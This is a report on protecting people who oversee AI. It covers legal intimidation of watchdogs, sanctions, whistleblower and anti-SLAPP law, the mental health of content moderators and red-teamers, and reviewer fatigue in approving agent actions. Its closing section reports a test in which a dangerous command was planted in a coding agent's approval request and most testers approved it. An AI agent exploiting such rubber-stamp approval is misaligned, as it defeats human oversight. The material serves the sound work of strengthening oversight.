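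### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its move to become a for-profit business, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). OpenAI was defending itself at the time against Elon Musk, who had sued to stop the change. The nonprofits included Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, and The Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee.

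OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding The Midas Project, but it also asked for all the group's funding sources, with dates and amounts, and all its documents about OpenAI's governance. Johnston had helped write a 50-page report on the company that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so complying fully would have exposed them to OpenAI. He said he would gladly have answered the question about Musk.

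A sheriff's deputy served legal papers on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at home during dinner. OpenAI wanted Encode's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode had worked on and the legislature was still considering. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), he says he waited until the governor had signed the bill to make the accusation publicly, because he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from it.

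Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to find out whether Encode was working with the company's competitors. The other groups had also opposed the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. Kwon also said that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin and that having a sheriff serve a subpoena is standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

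The demands seem to have come to little, and no court appears to have ordered Encode or The Midas Project to comply. Encode answered that Musk did not fund it and that it would hand over nothing, and by 10 October 2025 OpenAI had not responded. Johnston also avoided producing most of what OpenAI had asked for. In August a judge in the Musk case had already said the court was reconsidering this line of evidence-gathering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to collect. In January 2026 another judge sent Musk's claims to a jury trial, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

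The subpoenas still did damage. When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, at least one of them citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Both groups kept speaking out, and even the head of OpenAI's mission alignment team criticized the company. But Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, another recipient, complained that people were now discussing subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

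### The US entry bans on five Europeans

On 23 December 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from the country, saying they had led organised efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring Americans. One was Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had helped to draft the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who lead HateAid, were also barred. The other two were Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for disinformation risk, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which publishes research on online hate.

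Eighteen days earlier, the European Commission had fined X, Musk's social network, €120 million in its first decision against a platform for breaking the DSA. Rubio called that fine an attack on the American people. French President Emmanuel Macron called the bans "intimidation and coercion", SpaceDaily reported, and Germany's foreign minister said the DSA has no effect outside the EU.

Ahmed had the most to lose because he lived in the United States as a lawful permanent resident. He sued, and on 25 December a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025).

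The main ruling came on 14 July 2026, in a case brought by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR), which has about 500 members in 47 countries. The government said it was targeting people who helped foreign governments censor speech, and that someone who merely argued for content moderation had nothing to fear. Judge James Boasberg found this hard to reconcile with the December bans, because the government had not linked any of the private researchers or nonprofit leaders to the use of a foreign state's power. In an earlier cable, the State Department had also told officials to look for fact-checking and content moderation in visa applicants' work histories.

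Boasberg concluded that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by penalising one side of a public debate, and suspended it while the case continues. The suspension covers all affected visa applicants, not only CITR's members, according to Fragomen's *Federal District Court Temporarily Stays State Department Policy on Visa Applicants* (2026). But he did not review the individual bans, and he declined to bar the government from retaliating against CITR's members because he saw no concrete threat with the policy suspended. At the end of November, CITR was still waiting for him to clarify his order, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

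The evidence in that case describes the chilling effects in unusual detail. Some noncitizen members refused to put their names to CITR's report on the state of their field, and others asked CITR to remove them from its website. Many stopped signing in or keeping notes at events. Most of the members who withdrew had not received a ban themselves. CITR suspended its meetings in the United States, shelved planned workshops on access to data, and split its annual summit in two so that nobody had to cross a border, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. These accounts come from people who were suing the government, but some of the claims, such as the suspension of meetings, would be easy to disprove if they were false.

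The effect on European enforcement is less clear. Early in January 2026, officials in Brussels said they planned to step up enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *EU Plans to Step Up Enforcement of Digital Rules* (2026). Later that month, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its chatbot, Grok. But officials also said they would focus more on discreet work and less on sensational penalties, according to heise online's *DSA and DMA*. This may be good regulatory practice or a milder form of the chilling effect. The bans didn't stop enforcement, but nobody outside the Commission can tell whether it dropped or softened any cases.

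### What sanctions do to a named official

An entry ban keeps someone out of one country, but financial sanctions affect them even at home, as judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague have found. By autumn 2025 the US Treasury had sanctioned six ICC judges and three prosecutors, and it added two more judges in December.

Judge Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, was sanctioned for a 2020 decision that authorised an investigation into possible atrocities in Afghanistan, including by US troops. In The Irish Times' *‘It’s surreal’* (2025), she says she lost her credit cards at once, whichever bank had issued them. Amazon closed her account, so her voice assistant stopped working. Money she sent as a wedding present went missing in the banking system for weeks. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, lost his accounts with Airbnb and PayPal, and booking sites cancel his reservations, according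 to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*.

Neither judge lives in the United States, but US companies have to obey the sanctions, and those companies run much of the world's payment and online services. Some European banks go further than the law requires. A bank may close a sanctioned person's account because it fears for its American business, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law. An EU law forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions, but only those that the EU has put on a list.

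The court kept working. Early in 2025 it paid staff three months' salary in advance in case its banks cut it off, and that autumn it said it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. A court official who had to report on Sudan did so by video, according to LRWC's *Attacks against the International Criminal Court*. These measures protect the institution much better than its judges, who still have to pay for groceries and book trains.

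AI overseers in Europe have reason to prepare for American sanctions. Von Hodenberg told the European Parliament that diplomats had passed on hints of further steps against HateAid, including the loss of bank accounts and online services, and that the group was already preparing. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the State Department promised to use financial sanctions as well as visas against what it calls censorship. A European AI regulator should check which of its suppliers are American and whether each senior official has an account with a local bank that does little business in the United States. It should also keep an emergency fund from which it can pay staff without an international card network. The models it tests may run only on American companies' servers, and no local supplier could replace that access.

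### Telling intimidation from ordinary accountability

Some subpoenas are legitimate. A company in a lawsuit is entitled to evidence, and watchdogs can be wrong or have hidden backers. An oversight body can rarely see the sender's motive, so it should judge the demand by features it can check. The table compares the two cases on five such features.

| Question | OpenAI's subpoenas | The US entry bans |
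|---|---|---|
| How broad is the demand? | Very broad: all donors and all documents on OpenAI's restructuring | Broad: officials treated ordinary research and advocacy as censorship |
| Is it relevant to the stated purpose? | Questions about Musk were; questions about SB 53 hardly were | Plausibly for Breton; not shown for the other four |
| Does it target individuals where an institution would do? | Yes, Calvin and Johnston as well as their groups | Yes, five named people |
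| Does the timing fit a legitimate reason? | Unclear: the lawsuit and the debate on SB 53 overlapped | Suspicious: 18 days after the fine on X |
| Will the sender narrow it? | Unclear: OpenAI went quiet after Encode refused | No: officials said they were ready to add names |

The bans on the four nonprofit leaders look like intimidation on every question, and Boasberg's reasoning supports that conclusion. OpenAI's subpoenas are a mixed case. A letter asking Encode about money from Musk would have been ordinary accountability, since Encode had taken a position in the lawsuit. The demand for its messages about a safety bill is much harder to explain. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Whether the sender offers to pay would be a useful sixth question, because a sender who only wants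 information has less reason to object to paying.

The test gives no clear answer on Breton. Rubio's department named him for a 2024 letter warning Musk that X would face penalties under European law if it did not curb illegal content. Breton was then an official with power over the company, and Boasberg accepted that the United States has a legitimate interest in foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech. Breton sent the letter just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, and the Commission said it had not agreed the timing or wording, so by the same five questions the letter doesn't look entirely like routine enforcement either. But he had left office more than a year before the ban, so the ban could only warn his successors, not change anything he did as a commissioner.

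Timing is the weakest of the five questions, because oversight and litigation often overlap for innocent reasons. The sender's willingness to narrow the demand is the most useful, because the recipient can check it by proposing a smaller request in writing and seeing how the sender responds. A demand that passes the whole test may still exhaust a small organisation. Its manager should answer the demand properly and look for outside help with the cost, without accusing the sender of bad faith.

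### Indemnity, immunity and insurance

An indemnity is an employer's promise to pay an employee's legal costs and any damages. It should cover subpoenas as well as lawsuits, let the employee choose a separate lawyer, pay bills as they arrive, and continue after the employee leaves. It normally excludes deliberate wrongdoing, so the contract should specify who decides whether an overseer acted in good faith, and that person should not be someone the overseer has criticised.

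An organisation with $20,000 in the bank can pay at most $20,000 of the costs it has promised to cover. Money also can't fix every problem. The European Commission offered to share Breton's legal costs, but he told the Parliament that the issue was political and that he wanted leaders to raise it with Trump. Once a person is under US financial sanctions, an American bank or insurer may not be allowed to pay them.

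Embedded evaluators face a different risk, because an AI company could claim that they breached its confidentiality terms. Their contract could rule out claims for damages over honest disputes about redactions, and allow the company to claim only against the evaluators' employer, not individual staff. A company that means to honour the evaluators' right to publish would give up little by agreeing to these terms.

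Immunity goes further than indemnity by blocking the claim itself, which reduces the punishment an overseer can expect for refusing to yield to pressure. British law, for instance, protects the Financial Conduct Authority and its staff from most damages claims over their official work unless they acted in bad faith. In the United States, when someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work, the government usually replaces the employee as the defendant. This initially depends on the attorney general certifying that the employee was doing their job, so it is less reassuring when the pressure comes from the government itself.

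Immunity for good-faith acts can leave people harmed by a careless overseer without compensation. It also doesn't bind countries that haven't agreed to it. ICC judges have immunity for their official acts under the court's founding treaty, but the United States, which never joined the treaty, sanctioned them anyway. Private evaluators and watchdogs generally have no such immunity.

A small watchdog needs to buy insurance before a dispute begins, as insurers' refusals to cover Johnston show. It should ask for cover against claims over what it publishes, and check whether the policy pays for answering a subpoena when nobody has sued it. Many policies pay only after someone makes a claim against the policyholder, and OpenAI made no claims against the groups it subpoenaed.

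### Legal defence networks

Since 2021, the Election Official Legal Defense Network has put election officials who face threats, prosecution or lawsuits in touch with volunteer lawyers, at no charge. Officials in small counties can get a lawyer whom the county may not be able to afford and who doesn't answer to its politicians. Nobody appears to have measured whether the network keeps officials in their jobs.

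AI overseers could build something similar. Lawyers helped Encode for free, and the Knight Institute and another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, brought CITR's case. But finding help after a subpoena arrives uses up part of the 14 days. A network could sign agreements with law firms in advance and check each firm for conflicts of interest, which may be common because AI companies are large clients.

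Volunteers are a better foundation for such a network than a shared fund. If 20 watchdog groups each paid $5,000 a year, the fund's $100,000 would cover two objections at the $37,000 budgeted above. If one company subpoenaed seven members within a few months, as OpenAI did, they would need $259,000. Ordinary insurance works because members rarely all need to claim at once, but a single lawsuit can affect many critics of the same company. A fund would therefore need a large reserve or outside donors, and might have to help the smallest groups first.

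### Laws against SLAPPs

A SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is filed more to burden a critic than to win. EU Directive 2024/1069 lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded SLAPPs early. When a court considers early dismissal, the claimant has to show that the claim has substance. Courts can also make the claimant deposit money for the defendant's costs and can impose penalties if the suit was abusive. EU courts must refuse to enforce a non-EU judgment if they would consider the original lawsuit abusive.

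Member states had until 7 May 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Malta did so in 2024. Where a state is late, the directive gives a defendant little direct help against a private claimant. It sets only minimum standards, and these cover civil cases with a cross-border element, so a German company suing a German watchdog over a purely German matter may fall outside it unless Germany's own law goes further. Before an oversight body publishes anything contentious, it should have a local lawyer check whether the country has adopted the directive and whether national law covers purely domestic cases.

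Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws, but there is no federal one, and federal courts disagree about when the state laws apply to their cases. California's is among the strongest. It usually pauses evidence gathering while a judge decides whether to dismiss the case early, and a claimant who loses at that stage pays the critic's legal fees.

None of these laws would have helped much in the two main cases. Anti-SLAPP laws protect people who have been sued, but OpenAI sent Encode and The Midas Project demands for evidence in a lawsuit against someone else. The EU directive excludes criminal and administrative matters, and no European court can cancel an American visa decision. Watchdogs would benefit more from a rule that whoever sends a broad subpoena to a small outsider must pay the cost of answering it. US judges can already order this in some cases, but the outsider normally has to hire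 a lawyer to ask for it.

### Protection for AI whistleblowers

Staff at AI companies need protection from their own employer. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most powerful models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. They need reasonable grounds for their belief but don't have to be right. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

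If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The six evaluators at Anthropic work for METR, so SB 53 doesn't protect them from losing their access. SB 53's protections also don't cover telling a journalist.

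European law protects a wider range of people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. But it covers only reports of legal breaches, and a frightening test result isn't necessarily a breach. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would extend federal protection to independent contractors who report AI dangers.

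Retaliation is illegal under all these laws, but an overseer may wait years for a court ruling. An embedded evaluator's contract can offer some protection in the meantime by listing the authorities they may always contact, regardless of its confidentiality terms. The evaluator's employer can also promise to keep paying them for a fixed period, perhaps a year, if the AI company withdraws their access after a report.

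## Limiting psychological harm to people who review disturbing material

Some oversight work can harm people psychologically even when nobody threatens or sues them. To find out whether an AI model will describe child abuse or encourage a suicide, somebody has to read what it writes. The best evidence on the effects of such work comes from studies of content moderators, who decide which posts, images and videos may stay on an online platform. Many moderators are in poor mental health, but researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the material and how much from how employers run the job.

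### What moderators do

A moderator often has 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift. Some employers expect more than 95 per cent of these decisions to be correct. Platforms outsource much of the work to companies whose staff tend to be paid less and have less protection than the platforms' own employees.

In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok, and interviewed 15 of them. Some job descriptions mentioned customer service or translation, and many moderators learned what the work involved only after they started. One had to keep refreshing an empty queue because the employer tracked how much of each shift staff spent using the system. Moderators also had to sign secrecy agreements that stopped them from naming the platform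 or describing the content, so they couldn't explain to friends and relatives why they were struggling.

*The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) reports on interviews with 11 moderators who had seen child sexual abuse material. Ordinary situations that resembled the material brought it back to mind. Some avoided children, and some became anxious, cynical or detached. These are signs of secondary traumatic stress, the trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering.

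Such changes could also affect an overseer's judgement. One former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that things which should never be normal had come to seem normal. A tester affected this way might rate a dangerous AI output as mild. This is an inference, because none of the studies discussed here measured whether distressed moderators made worse decisions.

### How common distress is

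*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) reports one of the first large surveys of content moderators. The researchers, from Middlesex University, measured distress over the past week with the CORE-10, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 40. Of the 213 moderators who began the study survey, 188 completed the CORE-10 and 167 finished the whole survey. Fifty-three per cent scored above the cut-off that separates clinical from non-clinical groups, and 34.6 per cent were in the moderate-to-severe range.

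Later papers don't always report these results correctly. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) says that 93.1 per cent of the moderators had moderate to severe distress. That figure is the share outside the healthy range, so it includes people with low or mild distress.

The Middlesex team recruited participants through professional networks and social media, so moderators who were suffering may have been keener to take part. To address this, Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at a single company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 80 per cent of its roughly 200 moderators responded (160 people). Of these, 24.4 per cent had moderate to severe distress, and 33.75 per cent reached the lower score that researchers link to clinical depression. These rates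 are lower than in the first survey but still high. The company itself sent staff the survey link, which may have made some of them cautious.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study funded by Microsoft, used more specific measures. The researchers first gave questionnaires to 166 moderators who worked for international contractors. Of these, 25.9 per cent scored above the cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5 per cent above the one for depression. The researchers then compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who did technical support or labelled ordinary data. Clinicians interviewed all 45.

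Five of the 19 Seattle moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but in interviews, clinicians found current PTSD in only one of the 19. An employer should therefore treat a high questionnaire score as a reason to offer an assessment, not as a diagnosis. Three of the 19 had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 in the other group. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as an eightfold difference, but that is based on only three cases.

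### Whether the material or the workplace does the damage

In the first Middlesex survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Spence and colleagues took account of supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. This suggests a good workplace might protect moderators from the material's effects.

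Daily exposure was linked to greater distress at the single company too. After adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job, moderators with daily exposure had an average distress score of 16.9, compared with 12.7 for those with weekly or monthly exposure and 12.3 for those with less. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, but moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored only slightly higher than those with less.

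The Washington team, Gauthier and colleagues, found instead that the number of hours a day moderators reported spending on distressing content predicted little about their symptoms. Stress, negative thoughts and avoidant coping, such as drinking or refusing to think about a problem, predicted much more. Moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellbeing had more symptoms of depression, though not of PTSD.

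These results conflict less than they seem to. The Middlesex surveys compared people who see distressing content daily with people who see it occasionally. Most of the Washington moderators saw it for about four hours a day or less, probably because their employers had set limits. That left few people with very high exposure for comparison. It would likewise be hard to show that smoking is harmful by studying only people who smoke 10 to 15 cigarettes a day.

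The Washington data also don't rule out a real effect. In the international sample, each extra hour a day was associated with a depression score 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 27, with a margin of error from 0.12 points lower to 0.65 points higher. For four extra hours a day, that range becomes half a point lower to 2.6 points higher. In the African survey, two-thirds of moderators saw distressing content several times a day. More frequent exposure was associated with more distress in that survey, even after Abdelkadir and colleagues adjusted for time in the job, platform and several other factors.

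Most of this evidence is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned each person only once. Like the survey of election officials who wanted to leave, it can't show what caused what. A lack of support may make people ill, or ill people may withdraw from their colleagues. Employers who hand out the worst material may also treat staff badly in other ways.

Adjusting for other factors doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose disturbing videos cause a moderator to withdraw from colleagues, and the isolation then makes the moderator depressed. Comparing equally isolated moderators would then make the videos look harmless. Spence and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with one of their measures, because trouble disengaging from work may be a symptom of distress rather than a cause.

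The Washington team questioned its Seattle participants again after three months. Negative thoughts, stress and avoidant coping at the start predicted later symptoms, but workplace culture did not. The evidence that culture matters therefore comes only from answers people gave at the same time as they reported their symptoms. The other predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the analysis doesn't seem to have adjusted for how depressed people already were. Someone who agreed with "I'm a loser" at the start may well have been depressed three months later because they were already depressed when they first answered.

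Most of these surveys, like those of election officials, also leave out anyone who has quit. Among the TikTok moderators in the African survey, the 34 who had left averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10, compared with 17.2 for the 44 still in the job. Perhaps the most distressed people leave, or symptoms last after people quit, or unemployment makes the symptoms worse. Former moderators with another job scored about 4 points lower than those without one. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' online groups, which may attract people with grievances, so the survey's averages probably don't represent all African moderators.

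Managers can limit exposure and improve support before researchers settle the cause of the distress. Daily exposure was associated with more distress in both Middlesex surveys, as was poor support in nearly every study that measured it. The Washington results don't show that viewing abuse images for eight hours a day would be safe in a friendly team. To separate the causes, researchers would need to assess people before they start the job and follow them for several years, including those who leave.

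### Which protections help

Software can make material less vivid by blurring it, removing the colour or muting the sound. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which blurring or filters reduced negative feelings without slowing the work. Those studies concerned immediate reactions, so they don't show that blurring prevents illness. Obscuring material can also make reviewers less accurate. A former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a tool which greyed out parts of an image hid the violations she was supposed to find, which lowered her accuracy score. Staff should be able to remove the blur when they need to, and managers shouldn't count an error against someone who left it on.

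The difference between daily and weekly exposure indirectly supports limiting exposure, and suggests that whole days without disturbing material may matter as well as shorter hours. Rotating reviewers between types of material is a common recommendation, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. It could even increase harm if it exposes a whole team to child abuse images that only two people would otherwise have had to see.

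Counselling has a mixed record. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, staff who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who didn't, but about the same level of general distress. Most staff said the service made them feel heard or valued. About three in ten were at least somewhat worried about confidentiality, and their average distress score was 5 points higher than their colleagues'. Distressed people may worry more, but mistrust could also stop staff from telling a counsellor anything important.

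All the moderators in the African interviews said a main reason they abandoned counselling was that what they told counsellors reached managers and colleagues. One interviewee calculated that two counsellors could hold about 42 short sessions a day for more than 200 staff. That is roughly one session per person each working week, so mistrust was probably a bigger problem than the number of counsellors. Counsellors should work for an outside organisation, and the employer should receive only the total number of sessions.

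Support from colleagues costs less, and the evidence for it is somewhat more consistent. In the first Middlesex survey, moderators who talked to colleagues about distressing content were less distressed, as were those who heard how their work had helped users. In the international Washington sample, moderators who had told more people about their job had fewer symptoms. These are correlations too, but acting on them carries little risk. Employers can set aside time for staff to talk and make sure secrecy agreements allow it.

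Employers can also screen applicants. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* reports that scores on one hiring test predicted later burnout and secondary traumatic stress among moderators. Screening doesn't make the job safer, though, and a test that is predictive on average will still be wrong about many applicants. A small organization that evaluates AI may also have only one applicant with the right expertise.

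### A company's study of its own wellness programme

TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs moderators, runs a programme of exercises meant to help staff cope with stress. Savio and colleagues examined it in a December 2025 study in *Frontiers in Psychiatry*. TaskUs employed all six authors, paid staff for their time in the sessions and collected the data. The company was in effect assessing its own programme, although the research team did not run the sessions.

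The study followed 311 moderators, starting in their first three months in the job. The last measurement, 11 to 16 months after they joined, included 131 of them. Secondary traumatic stress hardly changed. Burnout rose by about 1.2 points on a scale from 10 to 50, and satisfaction from helping others fell by about 1.6 points on a scale of the same length. Resilience, which the programme was supposed to build, fell slightly.

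Savio and colleagues suggest that the programme may have kept secondary traumatic stress from rising. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether stress would have risen without the programme. TaskUs had also used the screening test described above when hiring these moderators, which may explain why many had healthy scores at the start.

Another problem is that the number of participants fell from 311 to 131, and the researchers don't know who left the company, who ignored the survey and who joined too late for a third measurement. The published averages imply that the 180 missing people started with an average secondary traumatic stress score of about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for those who stayed in the data. This difference could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if struggling moderators dropped out.

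According to the paper, it would have been unethical to withhold support from a control group. That is a fair objection to leaving some moderators without support for a year and a half. But a company introducing a new programme can rarely train everyone at once, so it could decide by lottery which teams start in January and which in July, keep existing support in place for all of them, and compare the teams in June. An AI company with several testing teams could do the same.

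### Court cases, and a move from Kenya to Ghana

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. More than 11,000 people were eligible for at least $1,000 each, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, but it promised to improve access to counselling and to provide tools that mute videos and show them in black and white. A Spanish court later ruled that a moderator's mental illness was due to work.

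The largest group of diagnoses comes from Kenya, where the company Sama had moderated Facebook content for much of Africa. In December 2024 The Guardian, as quoted by Abdelkadir and colleagues, reported that more than 140 moderators there had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. The medical reports were evidence in a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. They show that many people were seriously ill, but they can't establish how common such illness was among moderators, because those who join a lawsuit are likely to be worse off than those who don't.

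Kenyan judges had ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although Meta argued that it was a foreign company. In 2025 journalists reported that Meta's contractor was now moderating content at a secret site in Accra, Ghana. Abdelkadir and colleagues decided not to recruit current Meta moderators because they feared that the moderators' employer was watching them closely after the site's existence became public.

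We don't know whether Meta's work moved because of the lawsuit. Either way, a moderator in Accra can't rely on a ruling by a Kenyan court. If staff win protection in one country, the next contract may go to another. A company that pays for moderation or AI testing can keep protections in place when work moves by writing the same ones into every supplier's contract, wherever the supplier is based. An auditor should ask where the work was done two years ago and, if it has moved, why.

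### People who test AI models

Some overseers of AI do red-teaming, or trying to make a model produce harmful output. A tester may have to pose as a white supremacist or as someone planning a suicide, keep the conversation going until the model produces such output, and then write up the result. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues acknowledge in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that Microsoft's testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing output and need mental health support.

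There is much less research on these testers than on moderators. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, and found that organisations marginalised vulnerable testers. More than half had been doing the work for less than a year, so the study provides little evidence about lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues cite other interviews in which testers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. Testers in an Anthropic project, however, said they felt positive about their tasks. These findings don't show what share of testers become ill.

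Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming carries a risk that moderation doesn't, because testers help to create the harmful material. They point to a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a computer-generated woman they knew wasn't real. The experiment supports the idea that pretending to do harm can be upsetting, but it is much weaker evidence that a tester will still be unwell a year later.

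Some differences probably make testing easier to bear than moderation. Much of the output is text and may not show a real victim. Testers employed by an AI company or an evaluation organization often have better pay and more control over their pace than outsourced moderators. Many also alternate between harmful content and ordinary technical work. Evaluators who look for signs that a model is deceiving its developers may rarely see violent or sexual material, and don't need most of these protections.

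Other differences make testing harder. A team of six can't easily rotate its members. Evaluators inside an AI company may be unable to discuss an unreleased model even with colleagues. Their contracts should let them describe how the work affects them, even if they can't say which model they tested or how they got past its safeguards.

Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing a routine from actors, who use exercises after a performance to separate themselves from a character. A tester could use a separate account for hostile conversations, close it at the end of the session, and spend ten minutes talking to a colleague about how the role felt. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps AI testers, but it takes little effort and is unlikely to do harm. Managers can also tell testers which of their findings led to a change in the model. Not hearing such news can be discouraging, as it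 was for the university tutors described earlier, whose comments on an AI assistant changed almost nothing for most of a term.

### People who label training data

Workers who label data for AI models can do almost the same job as moderators. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Sama descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for workers in Kenya to label, to train a safety system to recognise such content. These workers had the same kind of employer as Facebook's moderators and read similar material, so the moderation studies probably apply to them more directly than to any other group in AI.

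The label "data worker" covers many jobs, though. The comparison group in the Seattle study included people who labelled ordinary data, and the clinicians found no current mood disorder in that group. Employers should decide who gets protection based on what people see, not their job titles.

AI systems can now do much of the sorting, which reduces the total amount of disturbing material people have to see. But this can also leave each remaining reviewer with a higher proportion of disturbing items. Suppose a person reviews 100 items a day, 20 of them disturbing, and an AI system takes over 70 of the harmless ones. The remaining 30 items still include all 20 disturbing ones. If the manager refills the queue to 100 items with this new mixture, the reviewer will see about 67 disturbing items a day instead of 20. Managers should therefore count disturbing items as well as total items, and lower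 reviewers' targets when the proportion of disturbing items rises.

### A minimum standard

The standard below applies to anyone, including contractors, who regularly reviews disturbing material as part of AI oversight. No study has established a safe level of exposure. Moderators in the international Washington sample averaged three hours a day and still had high rates of symptoms, so the standard limits exposure to two hours a day. It also requires two working days a week without such material, because people with weekly exposure did better than those with daily exposure. Both numbers are judgements that better evidence could change.

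| Requirement | What the auditor checks | Grounds for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Honest recruitment | The job description and a realistic sample task | Anyone learned about the material only after signing a contract |
| At most two hours' exposure a day, and two working days a week without any | A log of hours and types of material for each person, compared with records from the review software | There is no log, or managers regularly exceed the limit |
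| Milder viewing by default | The review software, with sound off and images blurred until the reviewer changes this | Staff lose accuracy marks for using the protection |
| Breaks and reassignment without penalty | Targets, pay records and past requests to change tasks | Anyone lost pay or a good rating after stopping |
| Independent counselling within a week | The contract with an outside counsellor trained in trauma, and every report the employer receives | The employer can find out who attended or what they said |
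| Freedom to talk about the effects of the work | The secrecy agreement | It forbids such talk with a clinician, lawyer, relative or colleague |
| Counselling for a year after leaving | The budget, and a service that works in the person's own country | Former staff have to pay for it or make international calls |
| The same terms for suppliers | Supplier contracts, including those for work that has moved abroad | A supplier's staff have weaker protection |

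An auditor shouldn't rely on documents alone. One African interviewee said a project manager followed a visiting client's representative even to the toilet, to stop him from speaking to staff unsupervised. The auditor should choose whom to interview from the full staff list, meet them away from the office or by private call, and also interview at least two former staff. A useful question is "When did you last stop a task because it was too much, and what happened next?" If nobody has ever stopped, the auditor should find out whether staff believe they are allowed to.

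## Keeping reviewers of AI systems from being overloaded

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. Many agents ask a person to approve a step before they take it. Someone who gets five of these requests a day can read each one, but someone who gets several hundred starts to approve them without reading them carefully. The log still shows a human decision for every step, so managers can easily overlook the problem.

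### What experiments show about repeated approvals

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test so far, in which 1,053 paid testers did programming tasks with the company's own coding agent. Partway through each session, a research firm replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

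Anthropic had a reason to publish these results, because it was making an automated check the default in place of human approval. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, so tiredness may not explain the whole drop. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful in real work for this kind of approval to be a strong safeguard.

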